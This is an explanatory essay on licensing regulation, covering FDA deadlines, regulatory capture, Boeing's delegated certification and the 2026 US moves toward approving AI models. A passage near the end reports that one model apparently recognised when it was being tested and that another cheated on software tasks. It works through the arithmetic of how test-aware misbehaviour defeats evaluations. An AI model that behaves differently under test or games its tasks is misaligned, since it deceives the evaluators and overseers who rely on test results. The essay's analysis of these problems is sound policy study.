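Legislatures often respond to long waits by setting deadlines. A deadline does not increase capacity, so overworked reviewers have to spend less time on each application, refuse more applications or miss the deadline. The United States tried to avoid this problem in 1992 by introducing both deadlines for drug reviews and fees, paid by drug companies, to fund more reviewers.

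In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after Congress set deadlines for drug reviews, the FDA made a disproportionate number of approvals in the two months before a deadline (Harvard News Office, 2008). Of the 97 drugs approved in those two months, 14 (14%) were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious type, compared with seven (3%) of the other 216 drugs (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*).

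Drugs still under review near a deadline may be more difficult cases, which would cause more problems however long reviewers took. The study partly dealt with this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved in the months after it, which had taken even longer. The Harvard News Office reports that drugs in the earlier group were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter still warned that nobody could tell whether two more months would have made a difference to any particular drug. For example, Vioxx was approved just before a deadline, but its trials had not yet revealed an increase in heart attacks, so more time with the same data might not have helped.

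The FDA disputed the findings. CTV News reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their analysis and stood by it. Both sides found a difference in the same direction, so they disagreed mostly about its size and whether chance could explain it.

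Even if deadlines caused some of these problems, faster review may have been worthwhile. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews since 1992 had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken no more than 56,000. These estimates cover the fees and deadlines together, so they don't show that the deadlines were necessary. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that the FDA could review drugs just as fast, without the added risk, if it relied more on extra staff and less on deadlines. In the queue formula, extra staff raise *μ*, while a deadline only limits *T*.

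### AI for applicants and for reviewers

Applicants who use AI to write documents may submit more applications, and reviewers who use it may decide them faster. In the earlier example, an agency receives 95 applications a year and can review 100. If AI increased both numbers by 20%, the average wait would fall from 73 days to 61. If it increased applications by 20% and capacity by only 10%, the queue would grow without limit.

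So far, applicants seem to have gained more, although the evidence is thin and comes largely from companies with an interest in the result. The drug company Novo Nordisk has said a language model cut the time it takes to draft a clinical study report, the detailed account of a trial sent to regulators, from more than ten weeks to about ten minutes. People still have to check the draft. Merck has reported a smaller saving, with the work on a first draft falling from about 180 hours to 80. Drug regulators are unlikely to receive a flood of applications as a result, because ten weeks is only about 2% of the time a successful drug typically spends in trials and review.

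Documents are a larger share of the work in a reactor application, so faster writing could matter more there. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, and Microsoft announced a tool that assembles the engineering and safety reports for reactor applications, which people then check and correct. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has objected to treating nuclear licensing as paperwork. Engineers often discover hazards while they work out how to justify a design, so they could miss some if a tool writes the justification for them. Developers also need a site, a customer and billions of dollars, and these needs limit the number of applications more than writing does.

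The FDA has introduced AI for its reviewers faster than most regulators. In May 2025 it announced the results of a pilot, and one official said AI had let him finish in minutes tasks that used to take three days. In June it gave all its staff Elsa, a language model that can summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help assess trial plans. But in July several current and former employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones, so they had to check everything it wrote. In December the FDA added tools that can carry out several steps of a task.

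None of this shows that the FDA now reviews drugs faster overall. A review takes months and involves many specialists, so one official's experience with particular tasks is weak evidence about the whole process. The health department also cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in the spring of 2025. It said it would spare reviewers, but they depend on other staff for much of their work. At the NRC, the 2024 law and pressure from the White House are more obvious explanations than AI for the faster reactor reviews of 2026.

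Applicants can also use unreliable AI more easily than reviewers can. A company can correct its model's mistakes before filing, and the agency may catch any that remain, but if a reviewer's model overlooks a danger, there may be nobody left to notice before the product goes on sale. Checking whether a claim is true also takes longer than writing it down. Cheaper applications may require a stricter test as well as more reviewers.

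The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research, has already had to limit AI-assisted applications. It awards grants rather than licences, but applying for a grant consists almost entirely of writing. In July 2025 the NIH said that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It limited each lead researcher to six a year and said it would not consider applications written substantially by AI. A licensing agency could not copy the limit so easily, because a researcher who reaches the NIH's limit can look for money elsewhere, while a company that cannot apply for a licence is not allowed to go ahead.

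## Capture and political misuse of the power to approve

Companies can win approval by influencing officials as well as by submitting a better application. If a drug would earn $10 billion, each percentage point added to its chance of approval is worth $100 million, whether it comes from stronger evidence or a friendlier official. A refusal or a long delay can also be worth a great deal to the drug's competitors. Because the company can't lawfully sell the drug without approval, officials can stop it by doing nothing.

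The power to approve can be captured or misused without bribery. Established companies may seek requirements that keep out competitors. An agency may come to depend on applicants for money, staff and information, or let them carry out some of its checks. Officials may also withhold an approval until the applicant gives them something unrelated to the risk.

### Established companies and their competitors

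In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". Djankov, La Porta and colleagues explain in *The Regulation of Entry* (2002) that companies can inform and organize themselves more easily than scattered customers can. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors and lets five companies charge 100 million customers an extra $1 a year. Each company gains $20 million a year, enough to fund a lot of lobbying. A customer who spent an hour fighting the rule would give up time worth more than the $1 at stake.

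American airlines are the standard example. From 1938 to 1978, an airline generally needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, notes that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The board asked whether "public convenience and necessity" required another airline, so existing airlines could object that a newcomer would take their passengers. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the board's permission, and they often charged about half as much for similar distances.

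But Congress ended the system in 1978 even though most of the large airlines wanted to keep it. Drug companies had also fought much of Senator Kefauver's bill before it became the 1962 amendments. Stigler's theory therefore describes some approval regimes much better than others.

A requirement can act as a barrier even if nobody designed it as one. Biber and Ruhl note that much of the cost of a permit is fixed, and that renewing one is usually easier than getting the first. In a 2010 survey of medical technology companies by Josh Makower and colleagues, the lighter approval route for devices cost $24 million on average. That is $24 a device for a company that sells a million, but $1,200 a device for one that sells 20,000. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that discusses legal scholarship, prefers to think of such costs as a tax on activities that harm other people. Permits are a poor tax by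 that standard, because money spent on paperwork is wasted, while an actual tax would raise revenue.

A regulator can also favour large companies without serving their interests. In "Protection without Capture" (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter modelled an agency that learns about a product while reviewing it. Approval is hard to take back, and a bad one damages the agency's reputation, so it waits until it is confident enough. This helps companies the agency already knows. Suppose, as a simplified example, that it approves a product once it is 99% sure the product is safe, and that each good test result doubles the odds. If the agency knows the company well and starts out 90% sure, it needs four good results, compared with seven if it has never dealt with the company and starts at 50%.

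Even when the agency applies the same standard to a familiar company and an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar one waits longer. Early applicants also have an advantage in Carpenter's model, because once patients have one treatment for a disease, they press the agency less for the next. Faster approvals for large companies therefore don't prove capture, though small companies lose the same time whether or not the agency is captured. Worse outcomes from large companies' approved products would be stronger evidence, but Carpenter and Ting found evidence that errors can become rarer as firms get bigger.

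### Money, expertise and jobs

Industry fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the FDA does not lose the fee by refusing. The industry has a less direct influence through the negotiations it holds with the FDA every five years over the fees and the performance goals that come with them. These give applicants a regular say in how quickly the agency should work.

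Regulators' dependence on the industry for information is hard to avoid. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who in technology often work for the dominant companies. An approval requirement partly corrects this by making applicants hand over evidence. But the agency still needs people who can tell whether the applicant ran the right tests, and those people could usually earn more in the industry.

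The prospect of a later job in the private sector can affect officials' decisions. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered the quality of the patents. Examiners decide applications as licensing officials do, although a patent gives its owner exclusive rights rather than lifting a ban. In 2015, however, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue securities cases more aggressively. The results may differ because a company benefits from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants a lawyer who has shown that they can win.

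### Delegated certification at Boeing

An agency without enough specialists can let the applicant's employees do some of its checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, had done this for decades. Engineers employed by Boeing acted as the FAA's representatives and approved much of the work on the 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and during development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful without properly informing key FAA officials. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed,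 killing 346 people in total.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's representatives had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on to the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before switching to the MAX. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

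The 737 MAX was formally subject to prior approval, but nobody independent of Boeing had fully examined the final version of MCAS, a system that could crash the plane. Part of the approval process had, in effect, become self-certification. Delegation does not always fail. From March 2009 to the end of 2018, while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work, only one passenger died in an accident on a large American airline. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA control over who could represent it and prohibited companies from interfering with those representatives. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS.

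### Approval in exchange for concessions

The legal scholar Richard Epstein was more worried about officials than companies. In 1995 he called the permit power a "racket" and "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power" (quoted in Biber and Ruhl). Johnston, who extends Epstein's argument, compares permits with the older common law, under which a landowner could build unless a neighbour persuaded a judge to prevent it. The judge would weigh the harm against the value of the building. Where the law requires a permit, an agency can make building illegal just by refusing one. An owner who builds anyway risks fines and prison, so most owners prefer to bargain with the agency.

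Johnston's main example is wetlands. Owners can often fill one if they pay a private firm to preserve undeveloped land elsewhere, which he considers a strange result for a system meant to prevent irreversible harm. But this payment at least protects similar land. Closer to what Epstein feared is the agreement Nvidia and AMD made in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of the revenue from certain AI chips in return for licences to export them to China. The export controls exist to protect national security, and giving the government a share of the revenue does not make the chips less dangerous.

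American courts limit what a government can demand in return for a land-use permit. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a government may ask a developer whose project would worsen traffic to give up land for a wider road, but that conditions unrelated to the government's legitimate interests in land use "amount to extortion". The law firm Taft explains in *Major Win for Property Developers* that the courts' test for these demands applies only to land-use permits. An AI developer could not rely on it, which matters more now that the US government has begun to intervene over individual AI models.

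The broadest evidence for Epstein's view comes from ordinary businesses. Djankov and colleagues compared what an entrepreneur in each of 85 countries had to do in 1999 to open a simple company. Canada required two procedures, which took two days, while Mozambique required 19, which took at least 149 business days. In Georgia the official route took 69 business days and cost $375, but a legal advisory firm could finish it in three days for $610.

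The researchers found no sign that countries with more requirements had better products, less pollution or better health, as would be expected if the requirements protected the public. These countries did have much more corruption and larger unofficial economies. More democratic governments also imposed lighter requirements, even at similar levels of income. The researchers concluded that the rules mainly benefit the officials who administer them. Many governments have since simplified the process. In a later survey, also called *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov counted 193 reforms in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008.

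These comparisons cannot show that the requirements caused the corruption. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that countries with weak courts might need more regulation, or might have copied rules that suit richer countries better. The study also excluded industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones. It is therefore good evidence against making every new company get approval from a dozen offices, but weak evidence against reviewing drugs or reactors.

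### General permits as a reply to Epstein

Biber and Ruhl agree that the permit power is vast and open to abuse, but think Epstein caricatured how agencies use it. A general permit leaves officials little to bargain over, because anyone who meets the published conditions can go ahead. Officials have more discretion over a specific permit, but the public can usually take part in the decision and courts review it more closely. By 2016, general permits covered at least 90% of the activities for which landowners sought federal permission to fill wetlands, so most of those activities did not involve the negotiation Epstein described.

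Biber and Ruhl also consider an agency that has a broad ban but issues no permits. It could ignore most violations and prosecute whomever it chose. People would be less certain of their position than if they held permits, and officials would have at least as much power over them.

The environmental lawyers respond that general permits are abused too. Sapp and colleagues argue that the Army Corps of Engineers has a strong incentive to stretch them, because they save it work and reduce political opposition. The Corps had 52 nationwide permits, and environmental groups had the resources to challenge only a few. One that they did challenge covers sea walls and similar structures. It sets size limits, but the Corps' engineers can waive them if they judge the damage to be "minimal", a word that Congress did not define. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines Protests and General Permits* (2016) similarly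 argues that a general permit makes sense for a neighbourhood power line with one pole in a wetland, but not for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long.

Both sides are partly right about general permits. The permits protect applicants from officials who demand too much, but they do little for the public when officials demand too little. They can make that second problem worse, since fewer outsiders get a chance to object.

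### The charge against Anthropic

In debates about AI, people use "capture" for opposite problems. Some fear that leading AI companies will obtain strict rules that shut out their rivals, as Stigler's theory suggests. Others fear that the companies will obtain weak rules or none.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts were concerned about weak or absent regulation, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Agenda-setting, such as persuading policymakers that regulation would let China win an AI race, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Direct lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13. Most of the experts did not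 think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The sample was small, and some of the experts' reasoning is now dated. One expert thought AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to make money from their products. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

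*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also found that companies used their influence mostly to push for less regulation. It identified 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, often accompanied by the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The paper does not claim to measure how much capture occurs. The record of American drug approvals suggests that the argument about innovation is sometimes correct, so a company that uses it is not necessarily capturing anyone.

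David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the opposite accusation in a post in October 2025. He said Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and damaging start-ups by encouraging state regulation (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

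A week later the company's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

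SB 53's exemption for small companies is good evidence that Anthropic was not using the law to drive them out. It tells us less about licensing, because SB 53 requires disclosure, not approval. Critics such as Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, point out that the company opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, before endorsing the much weaker SB 53. But Anthropic opposed an early version of SB 1047, and after amendments Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted high barriers should have liked the stricter bill from the start. A preference for SB 53 could mean that Anthropic wanted rules it already met, or that it sincerely thought SB 1047 was badly designed.

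The dispute returned in August 2026, after an investor criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied in writing that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading AI developers and favour smaller competitors. Sacks then warned that any AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would create a queue for model approvals and handicap the United States against China. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, although large chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison is limited because a restaurant permit costs far less than a drug-style review would.

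### Do companies ask for licensing to shut out rivals?

Executives' motives can't be observed directly, but Stigler's theory predicts that an industry's leading companies will want licensing as a barrier to new competitors, and will keep wanting it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was still a leading company with much to gain from a barrier, so either it had never expected licensing to work as one or it had decided that the burden on itself would be too great.

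The industry has not united behind Anthropic either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, describes the company as the odd one out in nearly every dispute over AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, would press the regulator to protect their work.

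Licensing could still entrench the leading companies, whatever their motives. Suppose complying costs $20 million. This adds only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it triples the cost of a $10 million model. A licensing rule that covers only the most expensive models would therefore spare small developers. It would still burden a company about to catch up with the leading ones, because they would already know the process and the officials.

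Even people who want regulation have reason to be suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues for regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those who complain of capture have interests too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that benefit from making such complaints. An investor in start-ups benefits from light regulation, much as a market leader may benefit from heavy regulation. Asking whom a particular rule would burden, and whether it would reduce the danger, is more useful than asking who proposed it.

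### Which safeguards work

Fixed, published criteria leave officials less discretion to trade for favours. They may also speed up decisions, as the FDA's guidelines for new medical devices seem to have done. But criteria can also favour established companies, as the airline board's did. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to match them.

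Deadlines make it harder for an agency to delay an application to extract concessions, provided that the agency loses something by missing them. Researchers have measured the effects of deadlines better than those of most other safeguards, but the results are only partly reassuring, because there have been safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Funding an agency independently of the industry it regulates would remove the industry from negotiations over the agency's goals. The money would then have to come from the legislature, which can underfund an agency it dislikes, and there is little evidence on whether dependence on the industry or on the legislature leads to worse decisions.

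The patent study is a good reason to limit job moves, but it did not test whether limits work. Such limits could also drive away the specialists an agency needs. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that few credible leaders on AI policy both have no ties to industry and would not seek work there after leaving government. Making officials wait before joining a company whose application they handled would probably deter fewer recruits than a general ban.

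Publishing the reasons for each decision is a small burden by comparison. Outsiders can then check whether the agency treats similar applicants alike and whether products from familiar companies turn out worse. With those checks, they could distinguish capture from the caution Carpenter described. There is less evidence that publication changes how officials behave.

The right to appeal helps most when appeals are quick. Let *V* be the value of an immediate approval, *p* the chance of winning an appeal, *d* the share of the value that would remain after the wait, and *L* the legal costs. An applicant does better to accept any demand that costs less than

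*V*(1 − *pd*) + *L*.

Suppose approval is worth $100 million, and the applicant could challenge an official's demand in a court case costing $5 million, with a 90% chance of winning. If waiting for a ruling would destroy half of the project's value, the official can extract up to $60 million even though the demand is probably illegal. If waiting would destroy only 5%, the limit falls to $19.5 million.

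Letting applicants appeal does not help when both the applicant and the regulator like the deal. Nvidia had little reason to sue over the 15% payment, although critics pointed out that the export control statute bars fees for licence applications. To catch such deals, the law would have to let competitors or members of the public challenge an approval, especially when the applicant is another part of the government. Such a right would also give competitors another way to cause delay.

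## Licensing the development and release of AI models

A drug company needs the FDA's permission at two points, before testing a drug on people and before selling it. A licensing law for AI could require approval at more points, because an AI model can do harm before the public has access to it. Spies could steal it during training, or the developer could use it internally.

### What could need approval

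| What needs approval | What a refusal could prevent | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | A dangerous model coming into existence | Capable models that take less computing power to train |
| Internal deployment | Harm from a model that only the developer uses | Secret use, which outsiders can't easily see |
| Release | Misuse by the public | Whatever the developer does with the model before release |
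| The developer itself | Work by companies with poor security or management | A dangerous model from a company in good standing |

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it, which allows the developer to withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then copy and alter. Once the weights are published, an agency cannot usefully revoke its approval, because other people may already have copies.

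In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. Such a statute need not require a licence. If it required developers to hold one, officials would not have to decide whether each altered model was a new product, but they would learn less about any one model.

### A proposal modelled on aircraft certification

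*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for licensing models, adapting the process that the FAA uses for new aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee a model through five phases, and the developer could not start the next phase without the agency's approval.

In the first phase, the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train move on to the next phase, although the agency can make exceptions for unusual designs. No model had reached that level when Salvador wrote.

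The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model and the training data, gives a timetable, and predicts how well the model will perform at several points during training. It also has to show that its safety measures would work for a somewhat more capable model than it expects, and that its data centres are secure enough to prevent theft. A developer that overestimates the model's performance has to pay for protection it doesn't need, but if its estimate is too low, it may have to stop training. For example, the agency could pause the run if the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through.

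Training usually takes several months. During that time the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. Doing this work while the model trains should shorten the delay afterwards. When training ends, the developer runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card that sets out how the developer may use the model, and any other use is illegal. In the last phase, the developer keeps testing the model for as long as it is in service.

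The list of requirements is the weakest part of the plan. Aviation rules can be very exact. One requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Salvador suggests a similar rule for biased answers, which standard tests measure, but does not attempt a full list. Nobody has an equally exact test for whether a model would help a terrorist or resist its developer's control. Salvador also warns that very specific requirements can leave out important dangers while giving an illusion of safety.

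The computing threshold would also soon be out of date. By Salvador's figures, the computing power that developers use for training has grown more than fourfold a year, so the largest runs grow about 16-fold in two years. Smaller models have also become more capable. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more ordinary models, and could still miss a small model as capable as the large ones Congress had in mind.

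### From the Senate hearings to the bills of 2026

Licensing became a serious proposal in Washington in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models. President Biden's executive order the next month went less far, requiring developers of the largest models to report certain test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

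By August 2026 members of Congress had introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both as early attempts to deal with the most capable models. The centre wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Models would be legal unless the president restricted them, so this power is weaker than the licensing that senators discussed in 2023.

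China has required something closer to a licence since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Legally this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for officials to accept it before they launch. The assessment focuses on political and other forbidden content. A company does not have to file for a model it trains and uses only internally, so the requirement would do little about a model that is dangerous before release.

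The European Union requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess whether the systems meet the law's standards before selling them. Most developers can assess and certify their own systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce serious risks, but they don't need approval to release them.

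### How well AI fits the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell asked why approval regulation is workable for drugs, and identified six conditions that AI may or may not meet.

Drug licensing relies on an identifiable product. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so a regulator can combine results from thousands of people. An AI model is less fixed, because its developer can retrain it slightly or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. When Anthropic's model Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, after the government had forced it off, it had a new safety filter and passed more requests to weaker models. Officials had in effect cleared a combination of model and filter. A licensing law would have to specify which changes to such a combination need a new application.

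The regulator must also know which firms to watch, and AI meets this condition better than the others. Carpenter and Ezell worried in 2024 that cheaper training might let many small organizations build powerful models. Two years later, the Center for American Progress still counted only three American companies with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Far more firms build products on these models, and they usually know too little about the models to test them properly.

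Tests that measure the risk are harder to find. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list all the serious harms from AI, let alone give each one a probability. Developers often hire people to try to make a model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming, but these testers tend to look for disasters they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

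They also mentioned the possibility that a model would behave well in tests and differently afterwards. This has become a practical problem. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, found more signs than before that the model could tell when it was in a test. A dangerous model that misbehaves in one task out of 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test tasks without misbehaving. If it recognizes 90% of the test tasks and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 74%. Evaluators would need 3,000 tasks to bring it back to 5%, and no number would be enough if the model recognized them all. Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests in the same way, but an engineer had to program them to do it.

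Models can also spoil tests by cheating. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting this behaviour, but warned that future models could hide it better.

The fourth condition is that the regulator can see the testing. The FDA knows about drug trials from the start, but five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised. The government watches banks more closely, with more than 60,000 examiners in the United States as of 2022. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, AI developers had no comparable oversight and documented their tests inconsistently. The government has since begun to test models itself. The law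 firm Steptoe reports that the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested Fable 5's new filter before the model returned.

Regulators also have to notice when someone develops a product. Illegal drug makers have trouble selling through doctors and insurers, and a secret nuclear reactor is hard to build. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need enormous data centres, but it is much easier for a company to hide what it does with a finished model. Salvador lists companies secretly using models internally among the main enforcement problems.

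Internal deployment also weakens the incentive that makes drug regulation work. Unlike a drug company, which earns nothing from an unapproved drug, an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software and do research, and may gain a lead over its competitors. By late 2026 the leading developers had internal models stronger than any they had released. A law that required approval only for release would not cover those models, and might encourage developers to keep a doubtful model internal, where fewer outsiders could find its faults.

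The last condition is an industry structure that supports the others. Drug regulation relies on a manageable number of companies, and on doctors, insurers and courts that watch what happens after approval. Few companies develop the most advanced AI, mainly because it is so expensive. But AI has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, who decides whether a product suits a particular person and notices when it goes wrong.

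Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the greatest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. They did not think these were permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop and improved along with pharmacology and statistics. Drug regulators learned a great deal from disasters that killed about 100 people, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that this gradual approach has a serious flaw if the worst harms from AI are hard to recover from.

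### How the United States began approving models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In response, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

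Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to impose export controls on the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic shut the models down for all customers to be sure of complying.

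The government acted because someone had found a way past the models' safeguards. Steptoe says the technique got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the government's concerns (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

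The government did not publish the directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad.

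OpenAI was next, introducing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of customers instead of the public, at the government's request. According to Steptoe, the group consisted of about 20 organizations, all approved by the White House, and the list was secret and closed to applications. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*). OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

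The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a review, and the models came back online the next day, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

The voluntary framework that the June order had called for was still unsettled at the end of July. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they would really be voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it applied to or who had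 been allowed to read it.

### Why both sides call it licensing

An American developer can still lawfully release a new model in the United States without asking permission, as long as the government has not acted against it. But the likely consequences of doing so changed in June. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, while GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for a general release. If a lost day is equally harmful in both cases, a developer does better to wait for the government whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 12/19, or 63%. The actual threshold is lower, because a shutdown also cuts off customers who already depend on the model.

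This is why people who disagree about regulation describe the result similarly. The Center for American Progress, which wants stricter rules for AI, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". After news about GPT-5.6 suggested that the government was not singling out Anthropic, Lee (2026) used a similar description in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

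They also share the same main complaint, that nobody outside the government knows what a developer has to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) doubts that even the administration knows which safety standards would satisfy it. An applicant can't prepare evidence for an unknown test, and nobody can check whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested. Suspicion was higher in this case because the Department of War had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February.

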